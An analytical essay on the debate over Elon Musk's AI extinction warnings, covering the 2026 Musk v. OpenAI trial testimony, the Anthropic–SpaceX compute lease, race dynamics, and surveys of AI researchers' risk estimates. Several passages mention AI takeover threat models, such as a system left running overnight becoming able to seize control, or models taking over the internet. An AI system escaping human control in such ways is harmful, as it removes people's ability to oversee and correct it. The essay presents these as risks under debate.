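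Ng, who is usually on LeCun's side, thinks the AI industry promotes fear of extinction partly for publicity. LeCun contradicted him when he described the same warnings to Forlini as "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine". If LeCun is right about their effect, the companies are hurting themselves by giving these warnings, which is easier to explain if Amodei is sincere.

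## Critics who shared the worry but rejected Musk's answer

Musk has also attacked Dario Amodei, whom LeCun called deluded for fearing AI. Amodei and several of the people at OpenAI with whom Musk has quarreled agree with him that superintelligence could end in catastrophe. These critics objected to his remedy of building the technology before someone worse did.

### Larry Page and human survival

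Musk's quarrel with Larry Page came before all of these and was about a different issue. By Musk's account, Page was cavalier about whether humanity survived. Musk, who lost patience with Page's reasons, is also the main source for them, either in his own words or through his biographer, Isaacson.

In Isaacson's version, Page asked why it would matter if machines replaced people, and called Musk a "specist" for minding. Musk gave a milder account at the 2026 trial of his lawsuit against OpenAI. According to NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios* (2026), he testified that he had thought of OpenAI as a counterweight to Google after realizing that Page, a close friend, was not concerned enough about the risks. Musk said AI might cure every disease and make everyone rich, but "it could also kill everyone".

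These are two different accusations. Someone who is not concerned enough about a risk may think the bad outcome is unlikely, and evidence could change their mind. In the account of the birthday party, Page thought machines might well replace people and did not see that as a loss. No discovery about AI could settle that disagreement, because it is about what is worth preserving.

The position Musk attributes to Page has some merit. If machines one day had richer lives than people do, preferring humans merely because they are human would need a defense. But the machines that outcompete people might not have lives of any kind. The AI in Musk's hedge fund example could start and win a war without feeling anything, and the world it inherited might contain no conscious beings. Page's view, as reported, also leaves out the people alive at the time, who would presumably object.

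Musk thought Google was careless with AI, so he helped start another AI developer as a counterpoint. SecurityWeek's *Worries About AI's Risks to Humanity Loom Over the Trial* reported his testimony that Google had "all the money, all the computers and all the talent".

### "Never stop being a jackass for safety"

By early 2018 Musk had decided that OpenAI could not catch Google either. KTVU's *Live updates* on the trial quotes an email in which he called Tesla "the only path to be a counterweight to Google". That February he announced at a company-wide meeting that he was leaving OpenAI.

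Joshua Achiam, now OpenAI's chief futurist, described the meeting to the federal court in Oakland, California, on May 13, 2026. He said it sounded as if Musk wanted to race toward AGI because he was worried about what someone else would do with it. Achiam and a few colleagues thought this was unsafe. He testified that nobody knew then which technical path would lead to AGI, and they could not rule out that researchers might leave a system running overnight and return to find it clever enough to crack encryption and take over the world. He told Musk so in front of everyone. Musk became defensive, and after a tense exchange he "snapped and called me a jackass".

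Achiam's argument applies even if the overnight scenario is unlikely. If a system might improve that suddenly, its builders have to find their mistakes before they switch it on, and a company in a hurry spends less time looking for them. Musk's good intentions would not make a mistake any less harmful.

Achiam said that at the next meeting he received a trophy from his colleague Dario Amodei, a golden jackass inscribed "Never stop being a jackass for safety".

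Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had testified about the same meeting a week earlier. He recalled Musk saying that he would not work on safety and that catching up mattered most. By Brockman's account, Musk told the staff, "If the sheep are dictating safety and the wolves are not, there's no purpose." The metaphor means that careful companies' safety rules protect nobody if a careless company develops the technology first.

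Both witnesses had reasons to make Musk look bad. Achiam's stake in OpenAI is worth more than $50 million, and Brockman, a defendant in the case, has one worth about $30 billion. They were also recalling remarks from eight years earlier. Musk's emails support their main point, that he wanted a much larger effort to compete with Google. But the emails don't show that he dismissed safety, and the evidence for that claim is Brockman's memory.

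Sam Altman objected to how much control Musk wanted over OpenAI. He testified that when the founders discussed a for-profit company, Musk wanted total control at first and suggested taking 90% of the equity. Altman said that when Musk was asked what would happen to that control if he died, he answered something like "maybe control should just pass to my children". According to Altman, the founders had not wanted any one person to control AGI, however good that person's intentions. Altman was using Musk's own reasoning against him, since Musk had co-founded OpenAI to keep Google from controlling AGI. Musk's side made the same accusation against Altman.

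### Danger at the trial

Musk's suit accused Altman, Brockman and OpenAI of betraying a charity. The jury was not asked to decide whether AI might kill everyone, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers worked to keep that question out of the trial.

She only partly succeeded with Musk. He testified that he had "extreme concerns" about AI and that it would be smarter than any human as soon as the next year. In March 2024 he had made much the same forecast for 2025. On April 29, William Savitt, a lawyer for OpenAI, asked him whether a for-profit AI company creates a safety risk, and then whether that applied to xAI. Musk said yes to both. He also said OpenAI's published safety documents lacked credibility. When Savitt asked whether he knew what a "safety card" was, Musk answered, "Why a card?" Savitt probably meant a system card, the report in which a laboratory describes how it tested a new model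 for dangers. Musk's question was awkward because he runs an AI laboratory himself and was accusing another of neglecting safety.

The next morning, before testimony began, the lawyers argued over what Musk's expert, Stuart Russell, could tell the jury. Russell was the Berkeley computer scientist who had answered Ng and LeCun in 2019, and OpenAI wanted to exclude his views on extinction. "We all could die because of AI," said Steven Molo, Musk's lawyer, adding that OpenAI presented itself as a company trying to prevent that. Gonzalez Rogers ruled against him. "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence," she said, though she acknowledged that a federal court might hold such a trial one day.

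She also told Molo it was ironic that his client, despite these risks, was creating a company "in the exact same space". She suspected that plenty of people "don't want to put the future of humanity in Mr. Musk's hands". Later that day, Molo asked Musk on the stand for the worst case, and Musk replied, "that AI kills everyone." The judge warned him not to make more statements like that.

Her ruling made sense for this case because the claims concerned promises about a charity, which OpenAI could have broken even if AI were harmless. Still, Molo had a point that jurors could hardly judge whether OpenAI had abandoned a mission of safety without hearing about the dangers it was meant to prevent.

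Russell, whom Musk's lawyers were paying $5,000 an hour, took the stand on May 4. He listed dangers that included discrimination, lost jobs, misinformation and chatbots that draw some users into psychosis, and he warned that the race to AGI was a threat to humanity. He said the first company to develop AGI would have a very big advantage and that its lead would grow. eWEEK's *Stuart Russell's 'Tension' Warning Shows the Gap in Musk's OpenAI Case* (2026) reported that he told the court there was a "tension between the pursuit of AGI and safety".

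A December 2025 RAND report, which eWEEK cites alongside his testimony, models the competition as a prisoner's dilemma. In this game theory problem, each side does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, but when both act selfishly, both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. A small example with two AI companies uses invented scores for how well things turn out for your company, from 1 (worst) to 4 (best).

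| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| You slow down | 3 | 1 |
| You race | 4 | 2 |

If the rival slows down, you get 4 by racing and 3 by slowing down. If the rival races, you get 2 by racing and 1 by slowing down. Racing is better for you either way, and the same is true for the rival, so both companies race and each gets 2, when each could have had 3 if both had slowed down. RAND found that competitors will keep having an incentive to accelerate until they have some means of coordinating, based on a shared understanding of AGI's global risks. Musk had made almost the same argument to the governors in 2017.

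Russell's evidence had limited bearing on the lawsuit. He had not reviewed OpenAI's corporate documents in detail or assessed its internal safety policies, so he could describe the pressure on AI companies in general but not say whether OpenAI had given in to it. Everything he said about racing applied equally to xAI. Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor, did testify about the company's conduct. He said that about 200 people there work on safety and that he had not seen the company put profit first, but he sits on OpenAI's board and so was not a disinterested witness.

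On May 18, after about two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late. The judge adopted their advisory verdict and dismissed his claims, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The court did not decide who was right in the underlying dispute, so its ruling does not vindicate OpenAI's safety record or show that Musk's fears were insincere. Musk said he would appeal.

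### Musk and Anthropic in 2026

While the trial was under way, Musk was becoming a major supplier to Anthropic, which Amodei had founded with other former OpenAI leaders. He had spent months insulting the company. In September 2025 he wrote that winning "was never in the set of possible outcomes for Anthropic". According to a timeline in *我看错了Anthropic！骂了大半年，马斯克突然改口* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 新智元, he joked in January that the company's name doomed it to become misanthropic, and in February he accused it of hypocrisy, taking training data on a large scale and hating Western civilization.

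On May 6, 2026, Anthropic announced that it would rent all of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data center in Memphis with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips. Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, nearly $45 billion in total, and either side could end the deal with 90 days' notice, according to IT之家's *马斯克回应SpaceX与Anthropic算力协议* (2026).

Musk presented the arrangement as conditional on safety. He wrote that SpaceX would supply computing power to AI companies that were "taking the right steps to ensure it is good for humanity", and that it reserved the right to reclaim that power if their AI harmed humanity. Willison (2026), in *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*, observed that Musk would presumably decide what counted as harm. Fortune (2026) noted that the press release omitted the condition and that it was unclear whether the contract included it.

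In July, someone on X suggested that Musk could kill Anthropic by cutting it off. Musk replied that he had been "clearly wrong" about the company and that it was obviously the leader in AI. He added that he would never cut it off in a way that hurt it badly, even though they were competitors (Zimmermann, 2026, *Elon Musk admits rival Anthropic is AI front-runner*). The promise was gracious, but it took away most of the force of his condition, because the threat of cutting Anthropic off was his main means of enforcing it.

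Musk and these critics came closest to agreeing in September. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, Musk first called the resignation a "psy op" and said it looked like a setup. He soon reversed himself, took credit for having warned about AI for years, and more or less agreed that the chance of extinction was about one in ten. On September 12 Amodei published his call to slow AI development, and Musk responded, "Dario is right" (Brewster, 2026, *'Dario is right'*). *Is AI safety a smokescreen?* (Legum, 2026) quotes Musk as saying on a podcast two days later that when many people from Anthropic and OpenAI call their own models very dangerous, "I think we should believe them."

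The inference is reasonable as far as it goes, because people who build a product usually know more about its faults than outsiders do and seldom have a motive to exaggerate them. But Legum cited one possible motive. The venture capitalist Roger McNamee argued, much as Ng had in 2023, that the laboratories were using safety to get rid of open source competitors. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, replied that the heads of these companies had given the same warnings before they had companies to protect. That is true of Musk, but his earlier warnings don't settle how to weigh what he says now that he has both a laboratory and a rental business.

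By November Musk was mocking the fear he had asked people to share. On November 11 IBTimes UK reported a sarcastic post in which he suggested that Anthropic might create the superintelligence it feared. Anthropic was by then SpaceX's biggest customer. Its filings showed agreements to spend up to $120.5 billion on SpaceX computing, according to IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* (2026), far more than the original deal. Later that month SpaceX was making more than half its money by renting AI computing to Anthropic and Google, according to Udinmwen's *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (2026).

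Musk's post was a fair joke about Anthropic, since a company that fears superintelligence and builds ever more capable models may well produce what it fears. But Achiam had made the same point to Musk in 2018, and Musk was now supplying the chips.

### If racing is the danger

Achiam objects that if racing is the danger, one more racer adds to it. His objection is addressed to people who, like Musk, already accept that haste makes catastrophe more likely. A new competitor can make matters worse by giving the others a reason to hurry and by adding one more party that has to keep any agreement to slow down. If each company independently has a 90% chance of keeping such an agreement, the probability that all of them keep it is about 59% with five companies and about 53% with six.

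In *The Big Whine*, the economist Dean Baker (2026) criticized Musk, Altman and Amodei more bluntly, comparing them to a fertilizer company that announces its product could give millions of people cancer but keeps shipping it by the truckload. He wrote that if they believe their warnings, the obvious solution is to shut down. Baker himself considers extinction from AI much less likely than a nuclear war started by Donald Trump.

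Musk replies that it is better for people who care about safety to build AI than to abstain. That was his reason for helping to found OpenAI and, on Achiam's account, for leaving it. This does answer Baker's objection. Closing the fertilizer company stops its poison, but if Musk had closed xAI, Google and OpenAI would have kept developing AI, and the people who worried least might have gained ground.

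In August 2026 Musk told the staff of Cursor, a coding company that SpaceX had just bought for $60 billion, that AI would inevitably become impossible for humans to control. SpaceX therefore had to build it before other companies did, he said. Landymore (2026), in *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible*, asked why it would matter who built it first if nobody could control the result.

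In court that April, Musk compared AI to a very smart child, which suggests an answer. If people can raise an AI to be honest, it matters a great deal who raises it, even if nobody can control it afterwards. So his position is coherent, contrary to Landymore's title, but it now depends on his company raising AI better than its rivals do.

### Is a careful builder better than none?

Musk's reply could be right in principle, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose that without him the race has a 20% chance of ending in catastrophe. His company joins, has a one-in-five chance of finishing first, and is careful enough to halve the risk to 10% if it wins. If the others carry on as before, the total risk falls to 18% (a fifth of 10% plus four-fifths of 20%). But if his arrival makes them hurry, and the risk when one of them wins rises to 23%, the total is 20.4%, slightly worse than if he had stayed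 out. Joining reduces the total risk only if the risk when another company wins stays below 22.5%. It cannot help if his company is no more careful than the rest.

The figures are invented, but they show what Musk would need to establish. His company must be much more careful than its competitors, have a real chance of winning, and not speed the others up by much.

There is little evidence that xAI is careful. Musk conceded under oath that it has the same safety risk as other for-profit laboratories. Euronews (2026) reported that in early 2026 its chatbot, Grok, generated at least 1.8 million sexualized depictions of women in nine days, along with images of minors, and that regulators on three continents opened investigations. Axios' *AI leaders versus Elon Musk* reported that Musk blamed users for "adversarial hacking" of Grok and said the company had fixed the problem. A company could be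 lax about such images and still be strict about keeping control of a superintelligence, but preventing the images was a much easier problem. Every laboratory knew that people would ask for them, and a company that puts caution ahead of speed would have dealt with the problem before release.

Axios also describes an episode closer to the racing objection. Anthropic lost a Pentagon contract in a disagreement over safety measures, and xAI and OpenAI, which did not hold out for the same terms, stepped in. xAI agreed to let the military use Grok. Russell describes competition wearing down precautions in this way, and Musk's company was one of the competitors here.

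Musk's chance of finishing first also looks smaller than it did when he founded xAI. In July 2026, a day after releasing Grok 4.5, he called Anthropic the leader. 新智元 noted that Grok 4.5 was behind both Anthropic's and OpenAI's models on an independent ranking. Even a careful developer in third or fourth place has little influence on what the leader does.

Renting out Colossus makes the third condition harder to meet. Anthropic would presumably have looked elsewhere for computing power, but it would have had trouble finding 220,000 chips quickly, so Musk probably sped up the company that was already ahead. He could answer that the lease lets him cut off Anthropic's access to the chips, but ending it under its published terms takes three months. Amodei warned in September that AI models might be capable of taking over the entire internet within six to twelve months. SpaceX would also lose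 its biggest customer by ending the lease.

The best argument for being in the race is that someone with a laboratory can offer to slow its work if others do the same, while someone who has abstained has nothing to trade. Musk has hardly used this argument. He was in a position to make such an offer when he endorsed Amodei's proposal, but his three-word post committed SpaceX to nothing, and two months later he was mocking the people he had agreed with.

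Much of this applies to Anthropic too. Amodei honored Achiam for objecting to a race, then helped found another competitor, arguing that careful people should be at the front. OpenAI's founders had made the same argument about Google. Each founder may have been right about the company he was trying to outdo, but anyone who distrusts the existing laboratories can make this argument, and each new laboratory is one more for future founders to distrust.

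## Did the critics speak for machine learning researchers?

Musk's critics often claimed to speak for AI scientists in general. Oren Etzioni of the Allen Institute did so most plainly in March 2018, at an exclusive conference that Amazon and its chief executive, Jeff Bezos, organized in Palm Springs, California. Metz described a recording obtained by The New York Times. The roboticist Rodney Brooks was debating Sam Harris, a neuroscientist and podcaster. Harris warned that the world was in an arms race toward AI and that researchers might not have time to make superintelligence safe. "This is something you have made up," Brooks answered.

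Etzioni, who was in the audience, then went up to the stage with Brooks urging him on and argued against Harris for three minutes. He said that the people on Musk's side were philosophers, social scientists and writers, not researchers working on AI. He called the notion that people should start worrying about superintelligence "very much a fringe argument" among AI scientists.

How many researchers hold an opinion is something a survey can measure. But a researcher who disagrees with Musk may be rejecting any of three claims:

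- that advanced AI poses an existential risk at all
- that the danger is near enough to act on now
- that Musk describes it fairly, with his demons and his advice to be extremely afraid.

An AI researcher can believe that AI will be dangerous one day, doubt that it will happen soon, and think Musk is a fool for the way he warns about it. Both sides have mistakenly counted such researchers among the people who consider AI harmless.

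### Eighty fellows and two headlines

Etzioni had already run his own survey. In March 2016 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) sent an anonymous questionnaire on his behalf to 193 of its fellows, whom it honors for significant work, usually over at least ten years. The questionnaire gave Nick Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked only when the fellows thought "we" would achieve it. Eighty (41%) replied. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* (2019) lists the results as percentages, from which the numbers of people can be calculated.

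| Answer | Share | Fellows |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni published the results that September under the headline that experts did not think superintelligent AI was a threat to humanity. He reasoned that 25 years is "beyond the foreseeable horizon", so by his reading 92.5% of the fellows saw nothing to worry about.

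Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, and Stuart Russell replied in MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that the headline could just as easily have been that 75% of experts think superintelligent AI is inevitable. That figure combines the 54 fellows who chose "more than 25 years" with the six who expected superintelligence sooner. Etzioni had grouped the 54 with the 20 who chose "never". Russell, one of the field's best-known worriers about AI, was among the 54 whom Etzioni had counted as evidence that experts were not worried.

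Dafoe and Russell's headline also overstates the result, since the fellows could expect superintelligence without thinking it inevitable. But they meant the headline as a joke about Etzioni's method, and their criticism of the method was correct. He had asked the fellows when they expected superintelligence, not whether they thought it would be harmful. A fellow who chose "more than 25 years" could still fear it, and one who chose "10–25 years" could look forward to it. Dafoe and Russell added that by Etzioni's logic people should also ignore climate change. Only the 20 fellows who answered "never" had clearly ruled out the danger Musk described.

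In a response that November, Etzioni apologized for quoting an anonymous fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump. He maintained that scientists should judge statements about AI risk by data and that he had supplied some. He did not explain how asking people about dates could show what they thought about a threat. Sixteen months later, he made the same claim in Palm Springs.

### Researchers who were already worried

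Etzioni was wrong to say in 2018 that no AI researchers took Musk's side on the danger. Russell had co-written the field's standard textbook. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, had written in his dissertation that a superintelligent machine would come close to "absolute power". Richard Sutton, co-author of the leading textbook on reinforcement learning (training a system through rewards), had told a conference that there was a significant chance of human-level AI within the audience's lifetimes, and that such systems "will not be under our control". Jürgen Schmidhuber, a pioneer of neural networks, had called Russell's concerns reasonable. All these statements date from 2015 or earlier.

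A list of eminent names shows that an opinion has serious supporters, but not how many. The critics could list Andrew Ng, Yann LeCun and Brooks in reply, but neither list would show the views of the thousands of researchers whom journalists never interview.

The skeptics' own statements were also milder than the headlines about them. By 2015 LeCun had said that even if an AI uprising was very unlikely and very far off, people still needed to think about it, design precautions and establish guidelines, although there was "quite a bit of time". Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, whom reporters often quoted as a skeptic, also doubted that the danger was near, but he thought that even a small chance of such scenarios justified some time and effort.

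In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, which Musk had helped to fund, brought many leading researchers together at the Asilomar Hotel on the California coast. On the second day, nine panelists discussing superintelligence each had to say whether it was possible. Metz reported that they all said yes until the microphone reached Musk, who said "No" and drew a knowing laugh. The panel is poor evidence about the field, because an institute concerned with existential risk organized the event and people can think superintelligence is possible without fearing it. But Etzioni attended, along with LeCun and Demis Hassabis, so he knew that not only philosophers and writers were interested in the subject.

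### Surveys that asked about harm

In 2012 and 2013, the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom sent a questionnaire to four groups of experts, including the 100 most-cited AI researchers, and received 170 replies (*Future progress in artificial intelligence*, 2016). Respondents assigned probabilities totaling 100% to possible outcomes of human-level machine intelligence, from extremely good to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". Dafoe and Russell reported that more than half of the most-cited researchers who answered gave the two bad outcomes a combined probability of at least 15%.

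That result is about the right subject, but it is weak evidence. Only 29 of the 100 most-cited researchers replied, so "more than half" could mean as few as 15 people. The 15% also includes outcomes that were only "on balance bad". The other groups included people who had attended conferences on AGI, so they were likely to take it seriously.

Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has since run much larger surveys. Her team writes to researchers who have recently published at the main machine learning conferences, so these surveys are the best available measure of mainstream opinion in the field. The team contacted researchers from two conferences in 2016 and 2022, receiving 352 replies the first time and 738 the second. In October 2023 it covered six publication venues and received 2,778 replies. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler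 and colleagues) reports the 2022 and 2023 surveys and compares them with the 2016 survey.

One question asked all respondents to suppose that machines will someday do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and to divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity. The median for the worst outcome, "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", was 5% in all three surveys. In 2023, 38% of respondents gave it at least 10%, down from 48% the year before.

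The team also asked each person one of three direct questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reused the main one and reprints its wording: "What probability do you put on future AI advances causing human extinction", or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the species. The 1,321 answers to this question had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, which was much higher because a minority of respondents gave very large numbers. A second version asked only about a disaster caused by people's inability to control AI, and a third only about the next hundred years. Between 41% and 51% of respondents, depending on the version, gave at least a 10% chance.

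The same year, Ng put the chance of one extinction scenario within a century at 1 in 10 million. The median answer to the hundred-year question was 5%, which is 500,000 times as high. Ng might still be right, but his view was not typical of people who publish machine learning research.

Even so, 68% of respondents in 2023 thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, though nearly half of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. Musk's critics could truthfully have said that most of the field was optimistic about AI, but they were wrong to infer that optimists saw no serious danger.

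The 2016 survey is the fairest test of what Etzioni said in 2018, because opinion shifted later. In it, 49% of respondents, too many to be a fringe, wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority. That share rose to 70% by 2023. But Grace's team defined safety research broadly, as any work aimed mainly at reducing the risks of AI, so some of the 49% may have been thinking of unreliable software.

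The team also asked a narrower question, closer to Etzioni's words. They summarized Russell's argument that with advanced AI "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want", and asked whether this was an important problem. In 2023, 54% called it very important or among the most important problems in the field. But respondents did not generally think it more valuable to work on today than other problems in AI, and in 2016 they had rated it less important and less urgent than they did later. Etzioni was therefore much closer to typical opinion on whether researchers should start working on the problem now than on whether there was anything to worry about.

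### Low response and leading questions

Only 17% of the researchers Grace's team contacted in 2022 took the survey, and only 15% in 2023. If worried researchers were more likely to respond, the results overstate how worried the field is.

In 2023, about 1,030 survey respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome. Even if every researcher who ignored the invitation would have answered zero, which is very unlikely, those respondents would still be about one in twenty of everyone contacted. That is a small minority, but everyone contacted had recently published at leading venues.

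AI Impacts' *FAQ*, written by Grace, gives reasons for thinking that the true bias is much smaller. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", the team paid people to take part, and about 95% of those who answered one question reached the end. Grace also looked separately at people who had thought "very little" or "a little" about the social effects of machines smarter than humans. Their median was also 5%, the same as everyone else's, so strongly worried respondents cannot be responsible for that figure. But the match also suggests that many people who had barely considered the question used 5% to mean "unlikely, but I can't rule it out".

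Who answers a survey can affect the results. Researchers put nearly the same question to the audience of a public event at Harvard about AI and existential risk, people who had chosen to spend an evening on the subject. The audience's median answer before the event began was between 40% and 60%.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* collected objections from researchers. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the AAAI, declined to take part after reading the questions. He objected that some of them required respondents to assume that machines will be able to outperform people at everything. That is a fair complaint about the question with five outcomes, but the direct question about extinction didn't include that assumption and had the same median answer. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part and regretted it, because the survey's questions about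 extinction didn't specify how it would happen. His objection is a good reason to distrust the median as a forecast, but a weaker reason to doubt that the respondents were concerned.

Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, noted that the survey left out the main conferences on AI ethics, whose authors might well have answered differently. Others pointed to AI Impacts' funding from organizations associated with effective altruism. Grace answered that she had written one of the best pieces on the arguments against expecting AI to cause human extinction.

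The answers are also inconsistent, which is a more damaging problem. The median estimate was 10% for extinction through loss of control of AI but only 5% for extinction caused by AI in any way, which includes loss of control. Different people answered the two questions, but the groups were large and random, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Naming a cause apparently made the disaster easier to imagine. Grace and colleagues cite an even larger effect in a study of college graduates, whose estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on whether the question included examples of other very unlikely events.

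Surveys by other teams found lower numbers. In 2019, the median machine learning researcher in one survey put the chance of extremely bad outcomes at 2%. In 2022, 36% of 327 computational linguists agreed that AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. The results vary enough that the exact percentages deserve little trust. But whether the typical researcher would say 2% or 10%, the surveys don't support Etzioni's claim that this was a fringe opinion, because no survey of machine learning researchers that asked about catastrophe has found that nearly all of them dismiss the risk.

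### How near, and how important

The critics represented the field better on timing. In 2022, Grace's respondents gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2060, almost the same date as in 2016. That fits Ng's and Etzioni's view that the matter could wait. By 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, the estimate had moved up to 2047.

These forecasts also depend heavily on wording. When the team asked in 2023 about machines taking over every occupation instead of every task, the date for an even chance was 2116, about 70 years later. The two events are nearly the same, since an occupation consists of tasks, so the gap shows how little basis most researchers had for their forecasts.

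LeCun's doubts about language models have had majority support. In an AAAI survey of 475 people, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

That figure comes from *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), whose own survey seems to support Etzioni. In June and July 2024, the team invited 99,516 people who had published AI papers and analyzed 4,260 replies. When asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?", only 3% named existential risk, while 11% named malicious use, 10% misuse and 9% misinformation. The team also wrote a public summary for the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, and answered "Our survey suggests not" in the headline.

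The headline claims much more than the question measured. If someone asked car owners for their one greatest worry about their car, many would say repair bills and few would say a fatal crash, but most of them wear seat belts. The headline's reasoning would imply that researchers are not concerned about bias either, which only 4.5% named, or about privacy, which 4% named. The response rate was also lower than in Grace's surveys. O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6%, but that counts everyone who started the questionnaire, and the replies they analyzed came from about 4% of the people invited.

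The survey does show that extinction is not most researchers' main worry, and that newspapers and politicians give it a larger share of attention than researchers do. This supports part of the critics' complaint about Musk. It is also compatible with Grace's results, because people can give extinction a 5% chance and still name misinformation as their main worry. Grace's respondents had similar priorities. In 2023, 86% of them thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, a larger share than for any other scenario listed.

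For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field emailed 1,090 people, most of them authors at a leading machine learning conference, and 111 replied. Of these, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 42% agreed that AGI was too far away to be worth worrying about. The two figures add up to 119%, so at least 19% of respondents must have agreed with both statements. Etzioni's survey could not detect this combination of views.

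Field found that opinions formed two clusters. Some respondents saw AI as a tool that people can control and switch off, as Etzioni and François Chollet had argued in reply to Musk. Others expected advanced systems to act as agents, with their own drives to survive and gain control. Respondents in the first cluster knew less about AI safety research, and 63% of the whole sample had at most heard of instrumental convergence, which Russell and LeCun had argued about in 2019. Field concluded that safety advocates should start by explaining their concepts. That may help, but LeCun knew the argument very well and was not persuaded. People who think a subject is silly also don't read about it, so skepticism could cause unfamiliarity rather than result from it.

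| Survey | Replies (response rate) | What it measured | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Etzioni, 2016 | 80 (41%) | Nearness | 67.5% say more than 25 years, 25% never | AI Impacts |
| Grace, 2022 | 738 (17%) | Existence and nearness | Median 5% for an extremely bad outcome; even chance of machines better at all tasks by 2060 | Grace and colleagues |
| Grace, 2023 | 2,778 (15%) | Existence and nearness | Median 5% again; even chance by 2047 | Grace and colleagues |
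| UCL, 2024 | 4,260 (about 4%) | Greatest worry | 3% name existential risk | O’Donovan and colleagues |
| Field, published 2025 | 111 (10%) | Existence and nearness | 77% say researchers should be concerned; 42% say AGI is too far off to worry about | Field |

### From 2023 to 2026

In May 2023 hundreds of researchers, executives and public figures signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*. The center, a nonprofit, said that people can find it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks of AI, and that a short statement might make this easier. The statement is one sentence, which says that reducing the risk of extinction "should be a global priority". Signers didn't have to give a probability or a date, so someone who put the risk at 1% could sign, and so could someone who put it at 50%. The signatures therefore show that many prominent people thought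 the risk was real, but not how large or how near they thought it was.

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who both signed, had changed their views most on timing. Hinton told The New York Times that month that he used to think machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did. In 2015 LeCun had cited Bengio as someone who thought there was plenty of time. By 2023 Bengio was giving a "twenty percent probability that it turns out catastrophic", as quoted in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025).

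Two converts do not represent the whole field, and neither do two skeptics, but concern has since become common inside the leading laboratories. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), including Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI. They warned of "a real risk" that AI development will accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the systems, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing it. They did not mention extinction, and people who sign a petition are not a random sample. But they belong to the group that Etzioni had said was not worried, the people who build the most advanced systems.

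In September, Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, said he now saw "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*). Christiano had worked on this danger for years, so his statement is evidence that researchers who were already worried think it has come closer, not that skeptics have changed their minds.

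In November, Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favor slowing or stopping frontier AI development. In Grace's 2023 survey, only 35% said that slower progress would make them more optimistic about humanity's future, while 39% preferred faster progress. The questions differ, so the rise is hard to measure, but a position that critics once treated as Musk's eccentricity now seems to have majority support, at least among respondents.

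### What researchers think of Musk's way of putting it

None of these surveys included a question about Musk. The closest question came from Grace's team, which asked 671 people in 2023 to what extent people's concerns about future AI risks come from misunderstandings of AI research. Of these, 44% answered "to a large extent" and 11% "almost entirely", so a majority thought that much of the public alarm was confused. In the same survey, 58% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, so at least roughly one in eight respondents must have held both opinions.

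The team also listed eleven traits that some of the best AI systems might have in 2043 and asked how likely each was. The median answer was at least an even chance for every trait except "take actions to attain power". Researchers were most doubtful about the part of the danger that Musk had made most vivid, the demon that turns against the man who summoned it. But most respondents did consider Russell's argument about getting what you ask for important, and that argument fits Musk's hedge fund example better than his demon.

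## Was the danger as remote as the critics said?

Surveys of researchers' beliefs about the danger can't show whether those beliefs were right. Only events can, and four claims by Musk's critics are specific enough to compare with what happened later.

| Critic | Date | Claim | How it stands in December 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ng | 2015 | AI may turn evil in hundreds or thousands of years | Too early to judge | Splinter |
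| LeCun | Jan 2016 | A machine that can beat a professional at Go is unlikely to exist | Wrong when he said it | Metz |
| Etzioni | Sep 2016 | Superintelligence is over 25 years off, "beyond the foreseeable horizon" | Open until 2041 | MIT Technology Review |
| Pesenti | May 2020 | AI is "nowhere near matching human intelligence" | Fair in 2020, out of date now | Smith |

### Go, creativity and doctoral theses

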